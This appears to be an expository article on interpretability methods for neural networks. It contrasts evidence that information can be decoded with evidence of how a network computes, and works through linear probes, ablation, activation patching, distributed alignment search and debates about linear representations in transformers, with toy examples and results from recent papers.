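# Readout-level and mechanism-level evidence in neural network interpretability

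## Reading information from a network and explaining how it computes

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Anyone with the network's weights can record every intermediate number, or activation, that it produces on an input, and can also change those numbers during a run. Interpreting the results is harder. For example, a language model can correctly answer that there are 99 days between March 15th and June 22nd. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) fitted a linear function to the activations of such a model and recovered the day of the year almost perfectly. When they removed the directions this function uses from the activations, the model's accuracy at counting days fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The date can be read from the activations, but this does not explain how the model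 gets from two dates to a number of days.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper also describes it as a channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the layers pass information to one another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

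A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: each attention head at position *i* weighs the positions up to and including *i*, and copies a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately and supplies most of the nonlinear processing. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer's update is

$$h'_i = h_i + \sum_{a} W_O^{a} \sum_{j \le i} A^{a}_{ij}\, W_V^{a} h_j, \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = h'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_i).$$

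Here $h_i$ is the residual stream at position *i*, and *a* runs over the heads. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what a head reads and what it writes. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ come from comparing a "query" vector at position *i* with a "key" vector at position *j*. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

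This design has two consequences. First, nothing ties the residual stream to its individual coordinates. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions or low-rank subspaces (sets of directions that span few dimensions) rather than single neurons. Second, whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Later layers multiply the stream by their own matrices, and any direction that a matrix maps to zero, known as a direction in its null space, has no effect through that matrix. The stream can therefore contain a date that researchers can read but no later layer uses.

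### Two kinds of evidence

A readout is a quantity computed from a network's activations, either by an outside observer or by the network's own output layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares both kinds from a single run, using a linear function of the activations and the model's yes-or-no answer to questions about which of two things causes the other. It finds information about causal direction in the activations that the answers don't express.

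Readout-level evidence shows that information is present in a network's activations, or that editing a subspace changes the output, without explaining the steps that produce and use the information. Mechanism-level evidence shows which operations the network performs when it runs normally, on which inputs and in what order. This distinction differs from the one between correlation and causation, because causal evidence can also be readout-level. For example, shifting the activations along some direction and observing a different answer is a causal experiment, but it may not show what the network does with that direction when there is no intervention.

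Papers use several names for this distinction. Fadnavis and colleagues describe a "decodability-use gap" and distinguish the readout from the mediator, the subspace through which the answer depends on the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder (association, intervention, counterfactual) and criticizes researchers for often reporting purely associational findings in the language of the higher rungs. It also cautions that moving up a rung, even to intervention, changes the type of evidence but does not guarantee that the evidence singles out one answer.

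For the cases that follow, a finer scale is more useful. Take some direction in activation space that seems to have to do with dates. A researcher might claim, in rising order of strength:

1. **The property can be decoded.** A function fitted on some activations predicts the date from others.
2. **The decoder survives changed inputs.** The same function, without refitting, follows the date when someone alters the part of the prompt that determines it.
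3. **Editing the direction moves the output.** Writing a different date along it changes the answer accordingly.
4. **The network normally uses the direction.** On unedited inputs, the answer depends on the value the network itself has put there.
5. **We know the operations that write and read it.** We can name the heads and feed-forward layers that produce the value, what they produce it from, and what later layers do with it.

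Decoding and editing give readout-level evidence, while only an account of the network's operations is mechanism-level evidence in the full sense. Showing that the network normally uses the information falls somewhere between, because it concerns ordinary operation but not the steps involved. A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, editing along a direction may change the output even if that direction is inactive on ordinary inputs, leaving nothing to decode there. Researchers often present an account of the operations as a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as a sparse part of the network's graph of components that is responsible for a given behaviour.

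### Linear probes and their controls

The simplest decoder is a linear probe. It computes $\varphi(h) = w^\top h + b$ to predict a number, such as a date, or $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$ to predict a class, such as a part of speech. The researcher fits the probe's parameters to labelled activations and keeps the network's weights fixed.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that adds three digits, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its hidden layer has three units, which hold *i + j*, *i + j + k* and *k*, and its output weights are 0, 1 and 0. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit reads *i + j* without error, which suggests that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third. The network does not compute the sum this way, because the first unit's output weight is 0 and the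 unit has no effect on the output.

Another weakness of probing, which concerned researchers earlier, is that the probe may learn the task itself. A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, so its accuracy may reflect its own capacity rather than the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

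Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested their control task on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict part-of-speech tags and, as a control, random labels assigned to each word type. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the tags and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the tags, so accuracy alone did not distinguish them. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), which suggests that part of the first layer's advantage came from easier access to word identity.

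Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcuts possible in each new setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and subtracts the score a probe gets on the shuffled labels. At the layers of main interest, all 50 probes still had a clear margin after this subtraction. The margin in area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

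These checks all test whether a good probe score shows that the information is present. The digit-adding network would pass them, since *i + j* is in that unit.

### Changed inputs and steering

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) define the lower part of the scale in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They studied a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their running example is a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction, such as a red mug.

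Weak decodability means that the probe has low average error on new data from the distribution it was fitted on. If every fitting example involved the red mug, a probe that always reports the mug's height would pass. Strong decodability requires low error after a transformation *T* that changes the inputs on which the property depends, with no refitting: swap "red mug" for "blue bowl" in the instruction, and the probe should now give the height of the bowl. Steerability concerns the model's behaviour. Write ζ(*x*) for the true value of the property on input *x*. The experimenter shifts the activation *z* along the probe's own direction,

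$$\tilde z = z + \frac{\zeta(T(x)) - \zeta(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which changes the probe's reading by exactly the difference between the old value and the new. The property is steerable to the extent that the model then produces the actions it would have produced on the transformed input. The score is the average divergence between the two distributions of actions, so lower is better.

The researchers measured task progress, the fraction of a task still to be done. A probe on the earliest layer they used predicted it closely, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). But when they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the probe's output hardly changed. Its output probably depended on the scene and not on the instruction. They then trained a probe at a later layer on data that included examples with swapped instructions,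 all labelled "no progress made". That probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, though including such swaps in the training data makes the test easier than the one in the definition.

The researchers tried to steer the policy by adding 0.2 of progress at the earliest layer, but probes on every later layer read the same progress as before, and the robot's actions did not move towards those of a later stage in the task. This shows that changing one direction at that layer, where the ordinary probe had missed the change of instruction, does not steer the policy. The policy may still represent progress elsewhere or in some other form.

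### Removing what the probe finds

If the network relies on a piece of information, taking the information away should hurt. Ablation does this by deleting a component or a direction from the activations. Let the rows of a matrix *U* be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace to be removed. The ablated activation is

$$h \mapsto h - U^\top U h.$$

In the digit-adding network, ablating the *i + j* unit turns (3, 6, 3) into (0, 6, 3), and the output is still 6. Ablating the unit that holds the full sum gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 0. A single ablation can therefore show whether a unit affects the output, which the probe could not.

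Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a general procedure for BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They fitted a linear classifier for a grammatical property, then projected the activations onto the null space of its weights so that it could no longer predict the property. They repeated this with new classifiers until none was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because removing enough directions of any kind will harm BERT's predictions.

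| Property removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |

BERT appears to rely on part-of-speech information. Removing it lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by less than 5. Phrase starts are easy to decode, but removing that information does not lower accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no discernible relation to how much removal lowered word-prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

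Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Their procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive. The finding about phrases is also limited, because it comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points, and random removal lowered it by about 0.3. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the point where they intervened.

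### Swapping values between inputs

Ablation tests whether a network gets worse when something is removed, while an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests whether the network gives a particular new answer when some of its activations are replaced. To patch activations, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces some of the activations in the base run with their values from the source run, and lets the base run finish.

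To know which answer to expect, one needs a hypothesis about the algorithm. Suppose again that a network adds three digits by first computing *S = x + y* and then adding *z*. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the algorithm gives 6. Give *S* the value it has on the source input (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network holds *S* at some location *L*, the same swap at *L* should make the network output 12 as well. In general, with $\mathcal{C}$ for the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, *b* for the base and *s* for the source, the test is whether

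$$\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{C}_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every pair of inputs. In the toy network with the idle *i + j* unit, swapping that unit puts a 9 where the 3 was and leaves the output at 6. The hypothesis fails, although a probe on the same unit had supported it perfectly.

When such equalities hold for all the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model in which interventions have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Geiger and colleagues brought this idea from the formal theory of causation into the study of language models in 2021. They applied it to a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the model partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm. A weaker recurrent network trained on the same task did not match the algorithm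 at all.

Swapping has an advantage over ablation because the network produced the swapped-in values, whereas it may never produce an ablated value. The mixture of swapped and unswapped parts can still be a state that no real input would produce.

### Distributed alignment search

The test above requires knowing where to swap. The variable may not occupy any particular set of neurons, in which case swapping neurons will miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that computes "*p* and *q*" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8.

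If the first hidden unit stores *p*, replacing its value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1) should act as if both inputs were 1 and make the answer "true". After this swap, the first unit is 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94, so they sum to 1.54 and the answer is "false". Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees before the swap makes their coordinates *p* and *q*. When the first coordinate is swapped and the result is rotated forward again, the units are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88 and give "true", as predicted.

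Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. Let *R* be a rotation of activation space, $P$ the projection onto the coordinates assigned to the variable, and $P_0$ the projection onto all the others. The intervention replaces the base activation $h(b)$ by

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\, h(b) + P R\, h(s)\big).$$

The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation *R*, to bring the network's output after each swap as close as possible to the algorithm's. The rotation is the simplest case of an alignment map, an invertible function that translates activations into the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS in these more general terms and includes a leftover subspace for activity that does not affect behaviour.

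Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures the fit. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{R,\,s}(b) = \mathcal{C}_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where *D* is the set of base-source pairs and $\mathcal{N}_{R,\,s}(b)$ is the network's output after the rotated swap. In the "*p* and *q*" network, the rotated swap of *p* is right for all 16 pairs. The plain swap of the first hidden unit is wrong only for the pair worked through above, so it scores 15 out of 16, or 94%, even though that unit does not store *p*. An IIA in the nineties can sound like near-proof, and how much it shows depends on how many of the swaps could have exposed a wrong hypothesis.

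On a harder task, the rotation made a large difference. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to say whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. For the algorithm that first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results, DAS reached an IIA of up to 100% in the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. DAS also reached 100% in a language model fine-tuned on pairs of sentences, for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But that subspace split into two parts, one for each word's identity, so the apparent representation of entailment was a representation of the two words.

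A subspace trained to produce the predicted outputs may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the hypothesis. In *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, for instance, a DAS subspace could correct a model's verdicts on sums, but it encoded the verdict the model was about to give, not whether the sum was true. Subspaces described as DAS subspaces also may not have passed the interchange test. Fadnavis and colleagues use the term for their day-counting subspace, which has not passed that test because they trained it by ablation rather than by swaps.

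### Rules for drawing conclusions

Some researchers now want explicit rules for what each result establishes, because so many methods are in use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field has good tools but no shared account of how to draw conclusions about mechanisms from their results. Their remedy comes from neuroscience, where the same problems arose first.

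Some of their principles concern what to look at. They say that the choice between neurons, directions, circuits and whole populations of units is itself a hypothesis, and that a tidy result at one level does not show that the computation is organized at that level. Every conclusion also depends on the measurement. Patching results, for example, vary with the score used and how the experimenter corrupts the input.

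The other principles closely follow the scale of claims. They distinguish information that a network merely represents from information that its later steps use, and causal relevance from causal role. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches stops their song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. The silencing had disrupted circuits further on, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region does. Ablating an attention head in a language model can instead understate its contribution, because later components can partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, and to predict from it which later quantities should change, how, and which should stay the same.

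Knowing each component's role does not explain how the roles depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, experimenters briefly silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, and its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both halves together, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to act. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. No experiment on one side alone could have revealed this, and the one-sided result, read as a simple ablation, might suggest that the area hardly matters.

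The essay contains no new experiments and sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough at any step. It also leaves open what counts as the same mechanism. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stays much the same across training and model size while the heads that implement it change. An explanation that names particular heads may therefore be correct for one model and wrong for another, even though both compute the answer in the same way.

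## How nonlinear computation can look linear or low-rank

A linear probe can fit a network's activations well, and a small subspace can carry a whole answer, even when the network's computation is neither linear nor simple. Either result may come from the choice of inputs or from the way the test works. Five functions, small enough to work out completely by hand, show how this happens.

### Five functions worked by hand

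Let $y = x^3$, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 1. By symmetry the best straight line passes through zero, and its slope is

$$\frac{E[xy]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{E[x^4]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{1/5}{1/3} = \frac{3}{5}.$$

The line's predictions have a variance of $(3/5)^2 \cdot 1/3 = 3/25$, and *y* has a variance of $E[x^6] = 1/7$, so the line explains 84% of the variance (R² = 0.84), even though the function is flat in the middle and has a slope of 3 at both ends. A line fits better on a narrower range, with an R² of 0.997 for *x* between 0.9 and 1.1. The first line fails outside its range. At *x* = 2 it predicts 1.2, but the function equals 8.

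The choice of inputs can also make a nonlinear operation look exactly linear. Let $y = x_1 x_2$, and suppose that $x_2$ is 1 in every example. The linear function $y = x_1$ then fits perfectly. Now let $x_2$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of $x_1$, and let $x_1$ average zero. The old fit has the wrong sign half the time, and its R² is −1, which means that its squared error is twice that of always guessing the mean. After refitting, the best linear prediction is zero, because $y$ is uncorrelated with both inputs.

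Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that small transformers can fail in a similar way when researchers simplify them. They trained models on nested brackets of 20 types, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They then projected the keys and queries of the second attention layer onto a few main directions. With only four, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model diverged from it considerably. However, another simplification, which made each position attend only to its highest-scoring key, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

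A probe can also read a quantity that the network produces only as a by-product. Let *a* and *b* be bits with values +1 or −1. No linear function of *a* and *b* predicts their product, but with ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0),

$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1.$$

If the bits agree, one ReLU term is 2 and the other is 0, which gives 1. If they differ, both terms are 0, which gives −1. Suppose a network has these two ReLU terms as its hidden units and subtracts the second from the first. Its output is $a + b$, the sum of the bits, yet a linear probe on the hidden units recovers their product without error. The probe's weights, (1, 1), are orthogonal to the output weights, (1, −1), so shifting the activations along the probe's direction leaves the output unchanged.

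If two bits are each coded as +1 or −1, their product is −1 when they differ and +1 when they match, which is their XOR. Linear probes on language models can read the XOR of two features even when combining them has no obvious purpose. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* considers the explanation that this happens "by accident", as a side effect of some other useful computation.

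Counting dimensions can also overstate how many variables a representation encodes. For example, an angle *t*, spread evenly around the circle, can be written as (cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*). Each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/2, and no two are correlated. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, therefore gives four components of equal variance, even though there is only one variable. Adding cos 3*t* and sin 3*t* would raise the count to six.

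Language models contain shapes like this. They represent days of the week and months on circles, and some networks trained on modular addition represent numbers the same way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues moved a model's hidden state along such a circle, which changed its output predictably. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text on a curved, low-dimensional surface.

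The largest components may also leave out something the network needs. In one small network described in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping two principal components was enough for the network to identify an easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

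The last function concerns causal tests. Suppose that $f(x) = g(Ux)$, where the *k* rows of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors and *x* may have thousands of coordinates. An interchange intervention on the part that *U* reads, with base $x_b$ and source $x_s$, gives

$$x^{*} = x_b + U^\top (U x_s - U x_b).$$

Then $Ux^{*} = Ux_s$, so $f(x^{*}) = f(x_s)$. The swap transfers the whole effect, whatever *g* does. For example, let *U* read two numbers, (1, 2) for the base and (3, 4) for the source. The swap changes the output from 3 to 7 if *g* adds them and from 2 to 12 if *g* multiplies them, matching the source's output in both cases.

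Swapping only the first number gives 5 for addition and 6 for multiplication, which distinguishes the two. But a network could multiply *u* by *v* directly or compute $[(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2]/4$, and swapping in other values for *u* and *v* can't distinguish these methods, because they give the same result for every pair of numbers. The subspace shows which quantities the network uses, but to find out how the network combines them, a researcher has to examine or change later quantities, such as $u + v$.

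### Replacing feed-forward layers with a matrix

On ordinary text, some feed-forward layers act almost like a single matrix. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured this in three small models, each with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Whipp recorded the input and output of each feed-forward layer on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and calculated the matrix and constant that best predict the output from the input. These are the R² values on held-out tokens:

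| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The three models share no pattern across depth, but each model's pattern was stable across texts. Its values from *Moby-Dick* and from a book of mathematical puzzles correlated with its Wikipedia values at 0.95 or higher.

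R² gives more weight to outputs that vary more, so a high score can come from one high-variance direction or from linearity across most of the output. GPT-2's third layer scores 0.996, but a map of rank 1 achieves at least 90% of that score, and the median R² of the individual output coordinates is only 0.16. The layer's high score comes mainly from one linear direction with very large variance, and most coordinates are not linear. Pythia's first layer has a lower score, 0.92, but is linear much more broadly. A map needs rank 376 to reach 90% of that score, and the median coordinate has an R² of 0.89.

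R² also doesn't measure how much the rest of the model depends on what the matrix misses. Whipp put each fitted matrix into the running model and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. In llama-160m's first layer, where R² was 0.96, the replacement raised perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. But in GPT-2's first layer, where R² was 0.79, it raised perplexity by only 2.6 points.

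A low R² also needs checking, because a linear map that hasn't finished training can make an almost linear layer look strongly nonlinear. When Whipp trained a linear map on GPT-2's second layer by gradient descent, its R² was only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution has an R² of 0.95. Training converges very slowly because the activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

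Whipp then tested whether simple products of features explain what the exact linear map leaves unexplained. Adding a rank-16 layer that multiplies features together usually raised R² by less than 0.01. Over the 36 layers, the gain was uncorrelated with the amount left unexplained (a correlation of 0.004). Whipp suggests that the rest is higher-order or distributed computation, but the experiment rules out only this simple kind of product.

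Averages can also hide rare but important cases in larger models. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced feed-forward layers with linear fits, one layer at a time, in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In the largest Pythia model, replacing one middle layer raised perplexity by 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised it by 513%. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in a token's prediction loss was only 0.003, but the 95th-percentile increase was 0.45. A linear fit can look good because few inputs reveal the nonlinearity, as with $x_1 x_2$ when $x_2$ is nearly always 1.

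Balogh first thought that these cases depended on the type of word. A classifier trained to choose between the matrix and the full layer had a direction that correlated with whether a token was a function word, such as "the" or "on". But this explanation did not hold for new text. For 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear layer in one set of Wikipedia articles, scores from those articles had almost no correlation with the same tokens' scores in other articles (0.041).

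One reason for the near-linearity is GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 and Pythia. GELU returns roughly its input when the input is above 1 and roughly zero when the input is below −3. A hidden unit whose inputs stay in one of these ranges therefore behaves linearly.

The reason the models differ so much is less clear. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and not architectural, since GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function but very different linearity values. Balogh points out that Pythia, unlike GPT-2, runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, and that it encodes position differently. Whipp's comparison shows that size and activation function alone don't explain the gap, but these other differences might. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require training the same architecture several times.

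### Keeping two directions out of four thousand

The feed-forward experiments replace an operation. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, instead remove most of the activations between operations and check what the model can still do. They look for a minimal viable subspace, the smallest subspace that preserves performance on a task when they remove variation in every other direction. At a chosen layer, they change the activation *h* at every token to

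$$h \mapsto \mu + U U^\top (h - \mu),$$

where the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors and μ is the layer's mean activation on unrelated text. All the other layers run normally. Gradient descent adjusts *U* to keep the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the intact model. In a second test, they remove the subspace they found and keep everything else.

The models judged whether short arguments were valid, answering 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. For example, "the desk is cool" does not follow from "the desk is pink" and "if the desk is cool, it is pink", so the correct answer is 2. Two directions out of 4,096 were enough for this task at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B.

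The test arguments included new phrasings and made-up words. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three test sets was between 0.97 and 0.99 before any intervention. It was between 0.96 and 0.99 when only the subspace was kept, and about 0.5, which is chance level, when the subspace was removed. On factual questions, word recall and multiplication, removing the subspace left performance largely intact, while keeping only the subspace severely impaired it.

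Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that the models have specialized machinery for logical inference. The function $g(Ux)$ suggests a weaker reading, because the layers before the projection have run normally and may have already computed whether the argument is valid. One direction can carry that verdict, since it needs only one number. The study's other results partly support this reading. Linear probes begin to read validity accurately at around the same depth, and the two directions in Qwen separate valid arguments from invalid ones. In Gemma, however, a two-dimensional version of the subspace groups arguments by their logical form, so it may hold more than the verdict.

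The task also requires fewer directions in later layers. We would expect this if earlier layers must still carry the premises and later layers need only the result, but the decline doesn't prove that explanation.

The middle-layer subspaces do more than switch between the output tokens "1" and "2", because many control tasks that use the same two answers still work after the subspaces are removed. But in the last layer tested in Qwen, the subspace seems to control these tokens. Removing it there reduced accuracy to 0% on factual questions with answers labelled 1 and 2, but had no effect on the same questions with answers labelled A and B.

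The numbers of directions are upper bounds because the search may miss a smaller subspace. In Qwen, a single coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards. The search at layer 6 initially failed, and the difference between the intact and restricted models' predictions stayed near ln 2, roughly what a model would score by guessing between the two answers. When the researchers required the subspace to include two specific coordinates, the difference fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034, so the initial failure was due to the optimizer rather than the network, as with Whipp's slow gradient descent.

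Kean and Boix-Adsera propose comparing these subspaces with ones that DAS has matched to particular logical variables. This comparison could help show whether the directions encode the verdict or the parts of the argument that the model uses to derive it.

### Whether transformers must store features linearly

The success of linear methods has led some researchers to treat linearity as a general property of neural networks. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Circular representations of the days of the week contradict the strong version, as do recurrent networks that store token positions in concentric layers. The weak version is hard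 to refute because its defenders can say that any counterexample is a feature it doesn't cover.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers makes linear features necessary. Attention heads and the output layer both read the residual stream through fixed matrices. Let *W* be one of these matrices and let $h(c)$ be the activation in context *c*. Suppose that a weighted sum of *W*'s outputs, with weights φ, gives the value of a feature in every context. Then

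$$\varphi^\top W h(c) = w^\top h(c), \qquad w = W^\top \varphi.$$

If two contexts have the same feature value, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*. The part of the activation that matters for the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

The theorem's conclusion, that a single linear readout uses the same direction everywhere, follows almost directly from its assumption that some linear function can read the feature in every context. The theorem does not require the model to use that function. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so if the output matrix has full rank, a suitable choice of φ can produce any direction *w*. The theorem then applies to any property that a linear probe can read exactly, whether or not a later step uses that property.

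Saurez and colleagues also tested what happens without a linear output layer. They trained a two-layer transformer, with a small nonlinear network as its output layer, to divide modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out examples, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded. The result shows that a network with a nonlinear reader does not need linearly readable features. Feed-forward layers are also nonlinear readers, so the argument does not guarantee that features used only by those layers are linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for features that work through query-key comparisons.

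In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects more generally to inferring linearity from architecture. The residual stream is a sum, but adding a vector to it at one layer does not just add the same vector, or a simple function of it, to later layers, because those layers compute new outputs from the changed stream.

For example, let the stream be a single number *h*, and let the next layer add $h^3$ to it. Adding 1 to *h* = 0 changes the result from 0 to 2, while adding 1 to *h* = 1 changes it from 2 to 10. Hewitt also shows that the activations of any feed-forward network can be written as a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest layer and 0 for the others, so being such a sum doesn't make transformers linear in any special way.

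The same objection applies to the claim that each layer reads the stream linearly. Without normalization, a feed-forward layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where σ is a nonlinear function. Multiplying by $W_1$ is linear, but the layer as a whole is not. It has the form $g(Ux)$, with $U = W_1$, and *g* can be very complex. If the rank of $W_1$ equals the dimension of the stream, no nonzero vector is in its null space, so the linear step doesn't limit which directions in the stream can affect the layer.

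Linear methods can work despite Hewitt's objection. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often changes high-level behaviour in useful ways, and suggests that residual connections may make functions that respond well to such additions easier to learn. But the architecture does not guarantee these effects, so researchers have to establish them by experiment.

Other theoretical results leave the same gap. Lee and colleagues point out that the main proofs that training encourages linear features apply only to the last layer, just before the output matrix. Experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the claim that a linear function can recover those features, and proves that nonlinear decoding can achieve more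 than linear decoding.

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example of computation without readable features. A computer performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted value that decrypts to the result the ordinary calculation would have reached at that point. *Representation biases* (2025) uses this example to illustrate how little we may learn about a computation from the visible form of a representation. Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why trained networks tend towards simpler representations.

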